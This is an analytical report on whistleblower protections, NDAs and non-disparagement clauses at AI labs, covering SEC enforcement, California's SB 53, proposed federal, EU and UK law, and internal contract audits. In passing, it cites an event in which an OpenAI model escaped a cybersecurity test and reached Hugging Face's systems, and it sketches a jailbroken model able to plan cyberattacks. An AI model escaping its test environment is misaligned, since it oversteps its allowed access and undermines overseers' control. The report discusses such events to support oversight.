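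| September 2024 | Acadia Healthcare, AppFolio, a.k.a. Brands, TransUnion, LSB Industries, IDEX, Smart for Life | Staff or consultants gave up whistleblower awards | In the same order: $1,386,000, $692,250, $399,750, $312,000, $156,000, $75,000, $19,500 |

The last row's penalties come from ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. The 2021 requirement was in a compliance manual, according to JD Supra, so an ordinary staff policy can break the rule just as a contract can. Monolith was privately held, so the rule can also apply to labs that haven't listed their shares.

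According to Goodwin (2023), the SEC found that even a harmless-looking statement in CBRE's template, which only asked departing staff to confirm that they had not filed a complaint, had an unlawful chilling effect. Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections has already written to the SEC when her severance agreement arrives with such a clause. She can sign and make a false statement to her employer, or she can refuse, lose the severance pay and probably reveal that she has filed a complaint.

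Award waivers discourage reporting indirectly. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Penalizes Seven Companies for Requiring Employees to Waive Rights*, the a.k.a. Brands agreement let staff report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and by mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). That averages about $5 million each. Someone who expects a report to end her career may need that money, so the SEC treated the waiver as an obstacle to reporting even though the agreement expressly allowed it.

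Ceresney, June and Riewe write in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC’s Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments* that in all seven orders of September 2024, the SEC was unaware of any company enforcing the clause or of anyone staying silent because of it. They thought the penalties depended largely on how many offending agreements the SEC had found. Andrew Ceresney was the SEC's enforcement director when it announced the KBR case, and he later joined a law firm that advises companies on avoiding such cases.

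The SEC's reading is open to challenge. KBR, D. E. Shaw and the seven companies settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no judge ruled on that reading in those cases. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) covers a debate about whether Congress gave the agency power to adopt the rule. One federal court in New York has rejected a challenge to that power, but a higher court could disagree.

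### What D. E. Shaw had to correct

Of these companies, D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm with about $109 billion under management, most resembles the labs. It made large payments depend on an exit document and first tried to correct its contracts with an email, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023).

From 2011 the firm's employment agreements barred staff from disclosing confidential information unless the firm authorised it or a law or official order required it. The definition included anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders knew it. An NDA with a definition that broad can bar some criticism of the firm, as a non-disparagement clause would. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to sign releases stating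 that they had not complained to any government body. The SEC found that these terms had at first deterred one former employee from contacting it.

In March 2017, after a series of SEC cases against other companies, D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff to say that no agreement or policy stopped them from going to a regulator. It put similar language in its handbook and code of ethics. But it didn't add the language to its employment agreement until April 2019, or to its release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating.

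The SEC treated the old wording as a violation for the whole period, regardless of the email. That seems right, because a person who left in 2022 had a release tied to a payment and, at best, a memory of a more generous policy. Google's assurance to DeepMind's staff has the same weakness, although the rule protects only reports to the SEC and so doesn't govern that assurance.

The firm rewrote the release, and from September 2023 it made reasonable efforts to write to former employees who might still believe the old terms applied. The seven companies of 2024 also revised their templates and tried to notify the people affected. Anthropic changed its severance template in 2024 but left many former staff to learn of the change from an internet forum.

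D. E. Shaw's letters went only to people who had signed a release since the 2017 email, or who had joined since then and left without signing the improved contract. Someone who signed a release in 2015 and left would apparently have received neither the email nor a letter.

The penalty comes to $25,000 for each of the 400 releases, and it also covered the employment agreements. A firm of that size could easily afford it. The public order may have had more effect on other companies than the fine did. When the SEC announced the case, its enforcement director warned "those drafting or using these types of agreements" (SEC, 2023), which includes the lawyers and HR staff who might otherwise reuse an old form.

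The order is also a reason to look again at Anthropic's standard contractor agreement, which has the same gap for voluntary reports as D. E. Shaw's old contract. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* notes that two of the September 2024 cases involved consulting agreements. The rule therefore isn't limited to employees. Nobody has reported an SEC complaint about Anthropic's form, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to it.

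### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that a group of whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and secrecy agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower awards. They also objected that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations.

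OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. According to Transformer, it insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. It published the whistleblower policy that October.

The two main allegations match earlier cases, in which KBR had required consent and Monolith had required the waiver. If the allegations were accurate, the SEC wouldn't have needed to find anyone OpenAI had silenced. OpenAI's policy wouldn't have been a complete defence either, because D. E. Shaw also had a policy that protected reports.

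It is harder to judge whether the allegations were accurate. The release that Vox published let departing staff file charges with government agencies and give them information, which is inconsistent with the claim about consent. But the complaint covered other agreements, and outsiders haven't seen all of them. No outcome has become public. The SEC doesn't usually announce investigations that end without charges, so it may have found nothing, dropped the matter or never opened a case.

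Even a stronger rule would not have covered most safety concerns. Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. If a lab tells investors that a model passed a test it failed, an employee can report that as a possible violation. Such reports have become more useful at Anthropic since it sold shares to the public, because its statements about safety now reach many more investors. But if a lab takes a dangerous risk and describes it honestly, it hasn't deceived investors, and an employee has no such violation to report.

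### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws have a similar limit. They protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries lab staff is not yet illegal.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an invented case. A lab's internal tests show that its new model, with a little jailbreaking, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cost tens of millions of dollars and cripple important infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee confidentially tells a government agency, and the lab fires her. When they wrote in mid-2025, it was doubtful that she would have a legal remedy, because it was unclear whether the lab had broken any law.

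Some workers are already protected when they report dangers that break no law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that most states protect only reports of violations, though New York is an exception. They discuss a real event in which an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

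One reason to tie protection to illegality is that a court can check whether a company broke a statute, whereas experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Employers could also fear that protecting warnings about danger would turn every dispute over a launch date into a protected disclosure. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to address this by excluding vague or trivial fears, but they also exclude some serious ones. For example, a researcher who thinks that a training method will eventually produce deceptive models may be right but unable to specify the danger.

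### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to fill the gap in June 2024 by asking the companies for promises. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
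- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets remained protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

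The last request is the most contentious because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public. A lab could object that each employee would then judge whether the channel was adequate, and that a mistake could reveal something useful to an attacker. But if the company decides whether its own channel is adequate, staff can never use the exception without its agreement.

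### California's SB 53 and its limits on NDAs

California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers. As with Rule 21F-17, having such a contract is itself a violation. The ban also covers internal policies.

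The protection is narrower than that wording suggests. It covers California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or inside the company to a manager or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They must reasonably believe that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

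An engineer who works on making a model faster and happens to see an alarming result may therefore fall outside the special protection, and contractors may too. Transformer noted that SB 53 dropped the broader definition of employees in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor had vetoed the year before. SB 53 mentions employees but not former employees.

California's general whistleblower law covers the engineer if she has reason to believe that the lab has broken any state or federal law. SB 53 extended the reach of this protection by adding new legal duties. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees her lab ignoring its own framework can now report a legal violation, rather than just a broken promise as before SB 53.

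The change only partly helps the employee in Bullock and Arnold's invented case. An attack that costs tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, so unless it could also kill or injure dozens of people, the lab's false statements might not concern a catastrophic risk. The employee would have a stronger claim if the lab had promised that particular test in its framework and then misreported the result.

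State laws also limit NDAs. Since 2022, under California's Silenced No More Act, an exit agreement may not stop an employee from discussing harassment, discrimination or other workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful, and a non-disparagement clause must include wording to that effect. The act doesn't restrict whom she may tell, so she can go to a newspaper.

The same act requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline, which Vox's readers found harsh, usually contained exactly five business days, so a lawyer may simply have set it to meet the legal minimum.

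Congress could still override some of these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, it could block SB 53's protections. General employment laws, such as the limits on NDAs, would be less likely to count as AI laws.

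### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. Obernolte, who has also backed limits on state AI laws, co-sponsored the House version.

The bill would protect current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or criminals steal a lab's models. Employees could report to suitable government officials or inside the company. The threshold is much lower than SB 53's because the bill doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

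Under the bill, no contract or condition of employment could waive these rights, and companies couldn't force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Bullock and Arnold think this would be a real improvement even if courts would already refuse to enforce many such contracts, because a clear federal statute would make a company's threat to sue less credible. But the provision they quote only voids such terms, so a lab could keep using a misleading template.

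In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their version also covers contractors. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, has whistleblower provisions too. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and no later report shows that Congress has adopted any of them.

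### European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, to reports of violations of the act. According to Kodama and Chen, staff could rely on this from August 2026 if EU law governs their contracts. The directive covers employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders.

The EU Whistleblower Directive also defines a breach broadly enough that it can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. Under this definition, a lab that followed the letter of the AI Act but left a serious risk untested might have committed a breach. Nobody knows yet how courts will apply the definition to AI.

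The directive prevents contracts from waiving its protections. Someone who reports within its rules also isn't liable for breaking a secrecy clause if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. She can normally go public only if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't acted adequately after at least three months, but she can do so at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This rule resembles the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, except that a court, not the employee or the lab, finally decides whether the conditions were met.

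Labs that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about "systemic risks" from their models. The code's definition of retaliation includes legal action. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information but doesn't have to identify a violation. Meta didn't sign the code. Since November 2025, insiders have also been able to report securely to the European AI Office through an online tool.

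### The United Kingdom

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. This rule applies to DeepMind's hiring contracts and to settlements such as Neel Nanda's, whether or not the document mentions it.

The definition of a protected disclosure suits AI risk better than most American law does. A current or former worker can disclose that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if the employer is acting legally, as long as the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest.

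A worker gains protection more easily for telling her employer or an official regulator than for telling the press. To be protected when she goes to a newspaper, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. She must also usually have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator already, or reasonably fear that doing so would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

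A DeepMind researcher who reveals that a model failed a safety test could meet these conditions. Sofia Liguori's remark that Google disgusted her probably couldn't, because it disclosed no information. Workers also have to judge whether they meet the conditions before they speak, and learn only afterwards whether a tribunal agrees.

On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced further limits on NDAs. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises that from January, victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will also be void where they would silence someone who has suffered or witnessed harassment at work. The government plans to consider freelancers next year. The announcement doesn't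 mention AI or safety.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, welcomed the changes but thought they didn't go far enough. She wants the law to ban NDAs and to apply to existing contracts. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), she argued in the annual Orwell lecture that AI insiders also need protection, because "the people who know are on the inside".

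Meta, Facebook's parent company, relied on a severance agreement Wynn-Williams had signed to obtain an interim arbitration ruling that prevents her from discussing her book. She is suing over the restrictions. Meta says the book contains false claims and calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies.

She is right that a law limited to new agreements would do little for current AI staff, most of whom have already signed their contracts. Companies could object that they paid for promises under the old law, which is a fair point about a severance payment but a weaker one about DeepMind's hiring clause. Banning NDAs would go too far for AI labs, which have good reasons to keep some technical information secret. Parliament could address her main concern by voiding non-disparagement clauses wherever they cover safety, while still protecting trade secrets.

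### A lawful practice and a newspaper

Suppose the researcher worked in California for a lab that used to spend six weeks testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and now spends two. No law sets a minimum length for these tests, and the lab's published framework promises them without saying how long they will last. She left a year ago under an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. Now she wants to tell a newspaper that the lab shortened the tests and that she thinks this could lead to many deaths.

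| Law | Former employee | Lawful but dangerous practice | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Covered | Not covered, unless the lab misled investors | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Unclear | Covered if the danger is catastrophic and managing risk was part of her job | Not covered |
| California's limits on NDAs | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Covered | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific | Not covered |
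| EU rules, for someone with an EU contract | Covered | Possibly covered, if the practice defeats the AI Act's purpose | Covered under conditions |
| UK law, for someone who worked in Britain | Covered | Covered if it endangers health or safety | Covered under conditions |

None of the American laws in the table covers both the practice and its disclosure to a newspaper. The lab could sue her under the NDA for revealing the change and under the non-disparagement clause for criticising it, so she would have to rely on the lab's own promises. Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement terms would protect her if she gave her opinion about safety, but it wouldn't release her from a duty to keep the test schedule secret.

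She could give the newspaper her opinion without the internal schedule if the lab has published enough about its tests for her to criticise them. That would avoid breaking the NDA, but it would still break the other clause. She could take the schedule to the California attorney general, though SB 53 might not protect her now that she has left. The federal bill would let her tell a suitable official about both the schedule and the danger, but not the public, even if the official did nothing.

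In London she would have a reasonable case, especially if she had complained internally before leaving and the lab had ignored her. But she would need to explain to a tribunal why two weeks of testing endangers people, and the lab would call experts who disagreed.

If the framework had promised six weeks of tests, however, the cut would violate SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law would cover current staff who reported it to a government agency. The state's limits on NDAs would arguably let her tell the newspaper as well, although a court might decide that a shortened test isn't an unlawful act "in the workplace". Her freedom to speak therefore depends partly on how precisely the lab worded its framework. A lawyer who removes the number of weeks to avoid a fine also makes it harder for staff to show that the lab has broken the law.

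## Which checks find the conflict

Many of these clauses are lawful, so regulators and courts are unlikely to look for them. A lab that wants its contracts to match its promises therefore has to find the conflicts itself. Four documented cases give some idea of how well labs and their partners have done this so far.

| Case | How long the term had existed | Who found it | What prompted the change | What stayed unrepaired |
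|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers | About five years, by Jason Kwon's account | An internal team, according to Kwon, then departing staff and Kelsey Piper | Piper's articles in May 2024 | Mutual clauses, and the company's control over share sales |
| Anthropic's severance agreements | At least two years, since Neel Nanda's dates from 2022 | The company's own review, then Oliver Habryka | Probably OpenAI's scandal, then Habryka's post | Past signatories had to ask for a full release |
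| Google DeepMind's employment contracts | Probably three years or more, since Sofia Liguori joined in May 2023 | Staff who reread their contracts after Liguori's interview | Google hasn't said | Every contract signed before the change |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract | Unknown, but it hid OpenAI's role from readers for six weeks | Epoch knew from the start; contributors learned later | The launch of o3, after which Epoch could disclose the funding | The contract is still secret |

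By the companies' own accounts, people inside OpenAI and Anthropic noticed the problem about a month before any outsider published it, but neither company had yet told its former employees. The companies apparently found it easier to notice the clause than to deal with the people who had already signed it, and outsiders helped mostly with those people.

Epoch's case is different because its leaders had negotiated the secrecy term themselves, so they already knew about it. They needed somebody to ask, before they signed, what the mathematicians would think of it.

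These cases don't show how often internal checks succeed, because a lab that quietly corrects a template has no reason to announce it. If there were 20 such conflicts across the industry, labs might find and fix 12, four might reach the press, and four might go unnoticed. The published cases would then include only four failures, even though internal checks had caught 60% of the conflicts. Published cases can still show how a check fails.

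### Approval by the board

A board committee could approve every standard form before HR uses it. Directors can overrule an executive who wants the clause.

At listed companies, directors or a compensation committee normally approve the equity plan, so they have a chance to notice a power to take back vested shares, but they seldom see the severance letter. At OpenAI, the pressure on departing employees came from several documents combined, and a committee that approved only the equity plan would have missed the promise to stay silent.

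Directors also have to read what they approve. Altman signed an agreement that let OpenAI cancel vested units and later said he hadn't known what was happening. A director who receives 300 pages before a meeting is unlikely to notice such a term. A single page listing every term that restricts what people may say, or that lets the company take back earned pay or block its sale, would help the committee. The page should also give a reason for each term. At OpenAI, this would have required someone to explain in writing why a former employee should lose vested equity for criticising the company.

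This check depends on whoever compiles the page. It also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's release protected its directors and investors from disparagement, so directors who reviewed that paragraph would have been deciding whether former employees could criticise them.

### A wider brief for the general counsel

Under American professional rules, a company lawyer's client is the organisation, not the executives who run it. If the organisation has publicly committed to openness about risk, its general counsel can reasonably treat a clause that undermines that commitment as a problem for the client. A lab could include this responsibility in the general counsel's job description and require the legal department to report any standard term that conflicts with a public commitment.

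Lawyers can act earlier than anyone else because they see a clause before any employee signs it. The conflict in Anthropic's severance terms would have been easy to spot. Sam McCandlish explained in one sentence that their routine use conflicted with the mission, and a lawyer could have written the same sentence years earlier if asked.

Counsel would be reviewing their own work, which weakens this check. OpenAI's exit letter named Kwon as general counsel. A lawyer who removes a protective clause also takes a personal risk for no visible reward, because executives notice when a former employee sues but not when one stays silent. Changing the job description alone won't change these incentives. Counsel should at least have to send each conflict to someone outside the legal department who could object, such as the officer responsible for the lab's safety policy.

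### Exit interviews and reporting channels

HR departments commonly interview departing employees and could ask them whether anything in the exit papers would make them hesitate to raise a safety concern. OpenAI could have learned of the problem without asking, because departing employees requested more time and one hired a lawyer. The critic who accused Anthropic of refusing to drop its clause described a similar objection there. If that account is right, both companies had the information they needed, but it went to people whose job was to get the papers signed.

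A simple log might have been enough to find the conflict. HR would record every request to delay, change or remove a term, and someone outside HR would read the log each quarter. One request might reflect an unusual employee, but five requests about the same paragraph would be hard to ignore.

The interview comes at a bad time, because someone waiting for a severance payment has good reason to be polite and may not have read the papers yet. A second conversation six months later, with an interviewer who has no say over her money, would probably produce better answers. Neither conversation would help current staff who signed a clause when they were hired, as staff at DeepMind did.

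Those employees could use an internal reporting channel. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites data showing that three-quarters of people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisations. Award winners are unusual because their reports led to successful cases, but the figure suggests that most whistleblowers raise the problem with their employer first.

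It is less clear that a contract clause counts as something to report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists OpenAI's examples of an AI safety concern, which include unsafe model outputs and gaps in adversarial testing. A clause in a severance letter doesn't obviously fit. Anthropic's public reporting policy covers breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now includes the commitment on non-disparagement clauses, so an Anthropic employee who finds a forbidden clause can report it as a breach of safety policy. Other labs could easily do the same by putting their promise about contracts into the policy that their reporting channel covers.

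Reporting internally has risks. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because people who report internally may simply be more numerous. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in Digital Realty is a more definite problem. Under it, someone who reports a securities violation to her employer but not to the SEC gets no protection from the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's award programme. Other statutes may still protect her.

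### Whether directors and officers have a duty to look

All of these checks are voluntary unless the law requires someone to look for conflicts. American company law requires this to a limited extent. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and Google's parent is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware court decisions apply to the people who run them.

The basic rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. Under the version that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in 2006, directors are liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just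 carelessness, and for many years they almost never did.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such suits more realistic. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food safety, and no real discussion of it in its minutes. The company followed routine food regulations, but the court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a business that made only ice cream.

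In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused McDonald's global head of HR of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own department, but it includes telling the chief executive or the board about serious problems there. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they knew.

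This ruling is most relevant to exit agreements, because the head of HR usually manages them. If a lab's head of HR learned that its severance template illegally discouraged reports to the SEC and deliberately did nothing, shareholders would have an arguable claim against them. Shareholders would have a similar claim against a general counsel who did the same.

It would be much harder to bring a claim over a lawful clause that merely contradicts the lab's values. A shareholder could argue that safety is as critical to an AI lab as hygiene is to an ice cream maker. That seems right, so the board needs a reliable way to hear about dangerous models. But the duty of oversight requires the board to keep itself informed about risks to the company, and mostly doesn't cover what the public is told. A non-disparagement clause mainly restricts what people tell the public, so a board could be fully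 informed about safety while its former employees stayed silent.

A shareholder suit also wouldn't compensate the silenced employee, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any money they win. Delaware lets some shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a longstanding Anthropic employee might qualify alone. But courts defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

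California's SB 53 may strengthen the duty indirectly. AIWI notes that the law requires companies to give their officers and directors quarterly reports on whistleblowing. If a report mentions an illegal clause, the directors can't later claim they weren't told.

### A document audit, step by step

An audit can catch what approval of single documents misses. The lab, the sums and the wording in this example are invented.

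The auditor starts by listing every document that might affect whether someone speaks up. The list covers everything from offer letters to releases, including the forms for contractors, evaluators and suppliers. It should also include the emails HR sends with these documents and every superseded version that still binds somebody. The old versions are tedious to track down, and easy to leave out because nobody uses them any more.

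She then lists the exact wording and date of each public commitment the lab has made, whether in its safety policy, testimony to legislators, survey answers or careers page. This lab has promised that "current and former staff are free to criticise our approach to safety".

The third step is to read the documents together. Section 7 of the severance letter looks fairly considerate:

> The Employee will not make any statement that could reasonably be expected to damage the Company's business or reputation. If the Employee breaches this section, the Company may recover the Severance Payment. Nothing in this section limits the Employee's rights under the Speaking Up Policy.

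But the Speaking Up Policy protects only "current employees and contractors", so the exception gives the employee no protection once she leaves. The equity plan makes this worse by letting the company buy back vested shares at their original price from anyone who leaves for "Cause", which it defines to include breaking any agreement with the company, even after the job has ended.

Suppose the severance payment is $75,000, and the employee holds vested shares worth $1.2 million that the company could buy back for $10,000. If she read only the letter, she would think criticism could cost her $75,000. Under all three documents, it could cost her $1,265,000, almost 17 times as much.

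Fourth, the auditor asks what a worried employee would conclude from the documents. She gives them to about ten people who didn't write them, preferably including a safety researcher and someone who has recently left. She asks each person whether they could tell a newspaper that the lab's published tests are too weak, what they might lose by doing so, and whom they could safely ask. Employees may believe the buyback clause even if no court would enforce it, just as tenants in Furth-Matzkin's experiments tended to believe whatever their lease said. If eight of the ten think they would have to keep quiet, the clause contradicts the lab's promise in practice, even if its lawyers didn't intend that.

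The fifth step is to rewrite the section:

> For twelve months the Employee will not publicly discuss the reasons for their own departure. Apart from that, and from the duty to protect trade secrets, nothing in any agreement with the Company restricts criticism of the Company. The Employee may report any concern to a public authority without telling the Company, and may disclose every term of this letter except the sum. The Company will not cancel, buy back or block the sale of vested equity because of criticism.

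The new draft fails the same test, because an engineer dismissed for objecting to a launch couldn't talk about it publicly for a year. Its first sentence needs an exception for reasons that concern safety or possible lawbreaking. The auditor should also get the equity plan's definition of Cause changed. Otherwise the next person to write a template could bring the threat back without realising it.

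Sixth, the lab should send everyone who signed the old version a letter from an officer with authority to bind the company. The letter should release them without requiring a reply and say that they may talk about the release. The lab should also post a public notice, because some addresses will be out of date, and publish the number of people it released. OpenAI's uneven emails and Anthropic's statement on a forum each left out at least one of these things.

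Finally, the lab repeats the audit every year and whenever it changes its equity plan or makes a new public commitment. A new commitment can conflict with an existing contract.

This kind of audit would probably have caught the terms at OpenAI and DeepMind. It might have missed Nanda's agreement, which his lawyer had negotiated, so the auditor should also read a sample of signed copies. The audit costs little compared with the alternatives, and a lab could ask one of its own models to do the first comparison. But the audit can't force the lab to act. If the auditor reports only to the general counsel, the general counsel can ignore the findings, so they should also go to a board committee.

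### Publishing the templates

If a lab publishes its templates, outsiders can do much of this reading for free. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms within a week of Vox's first article. Publishing the terms could have brought the same scrutiny years earlier, without the scandal. A severance template contains no trade secrets, and the lab can leave the sums blank. Job candidates could also compare labs' terms before accepting an offer, when they have the most bargaining power.

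Publishing a document won't reveal conflicts if nobody reads it, which may be why the gaps in Anthropic's published contractor agreement remain. A lab might also publish one version and negotiate harsher terms in private, so it should state how often it departs from the published version.

Labs have been more willing to publish their reporting policies, which set out how staff can raise concerns. Whether a lab publishes its policy is a useful test of transparency because, as AIWI points out, these policies contain procedures and guarantees, not commercial secrets. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies at the end of 2025, and AIWI reviewed the situation again in January 2026.

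| Company | Public reporting policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in October 2024 and later expanded from three pages to 13 |
| Anthropic | Published in December 2025, covering breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
| Google DeepMind | No separate policy, only Google's code of conduct |
| Meta | No, although its code of conduct mentions a policy that the public can't find |
| xAI | No, but the company reported having a private one |
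| DeepSeek, Z.ai | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found, although its code of ethics refers to internal rules |

No report since then shows that Google, Meta or xAI has published a full policy. Google had told the institute that its policy was public because its code of conduct was public, but the institute rejected that argument. Transformer reported that one unnamed company responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

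AIWI rated OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI gave its compliance team a central role, which partly answers the complaint that its lawyers controlled the process. It also promised to acknowledge a report within two business days, whereas in the institute's 2025 survey it had said it had no specific deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI's recommendations.

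The remaining gaps are mostly about whether anyone can hold OpenAI to the policy. The policy doesn't establish that OpenAI's promises against retaliation are legally binding beyond what statutes already require, and it describes no way for a whistleblower to appeal the outcome. OpenAI also doesn't commit to publishing how many reports it receives or what happens to them. No major AI company published such figures when AIWI launched its campaign in 2025.

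A company can have a good reporting policy and a bad contract, as D. E. Shaw did. The Future of Life Institute's survey is therefore more valuable for asking whether any employment or exit agreement contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

Anthropic answered that it had no such restrictions. That seems too favorable, since an ordinary confidentiality agreement could deter some disclosures. OpenAI admitted that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure" and that it still had mutual non-disparagement agreements in specific cases. OpenAI's answer is probably more candid than Anthropic's, although it looks worse.

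Google DeepMind answered in the survey that its clauses limited only public disclosure and left internal reports and reports to regulators unrestricted. About a year before its staff began comparing contracts, then, the company had acknowledged that some of its agreements could keep safety concerns from the public. The survey had no question about how long the restriction lasted or whether it covered criticism as well as secrets, both of which a copy of the clause would have shown. Without those details, a reader could easily have taken the answer to mean an ordinary NDA.

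### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page agreement with President Trump on controlling their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have. The first is a set of controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The others are an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

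The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They also aim for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them morally binding.

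None of the listed controls covers employment papers. The controls concern what models can do and how they behave, so an auditor could approve all of them without opening a severance agreement. An accord signed in Washington is also unlikely to lead anyone to check a British engineer's employment contract.

An auditor could still reasonably argue that these documents are in scope, because a control works only if people report its failures. If an engineer knows that her team skipped a required test but thinks she could lose her equity by mentioning it, the control is weaker than it looks. When financial auditors assess a company's controls over its accounts, they already consider whether its culture and management encourage honest reporting. An AI auditor could likewise ask to see what the people who run the safety tests have signed, and what they will have to sign when they leave.

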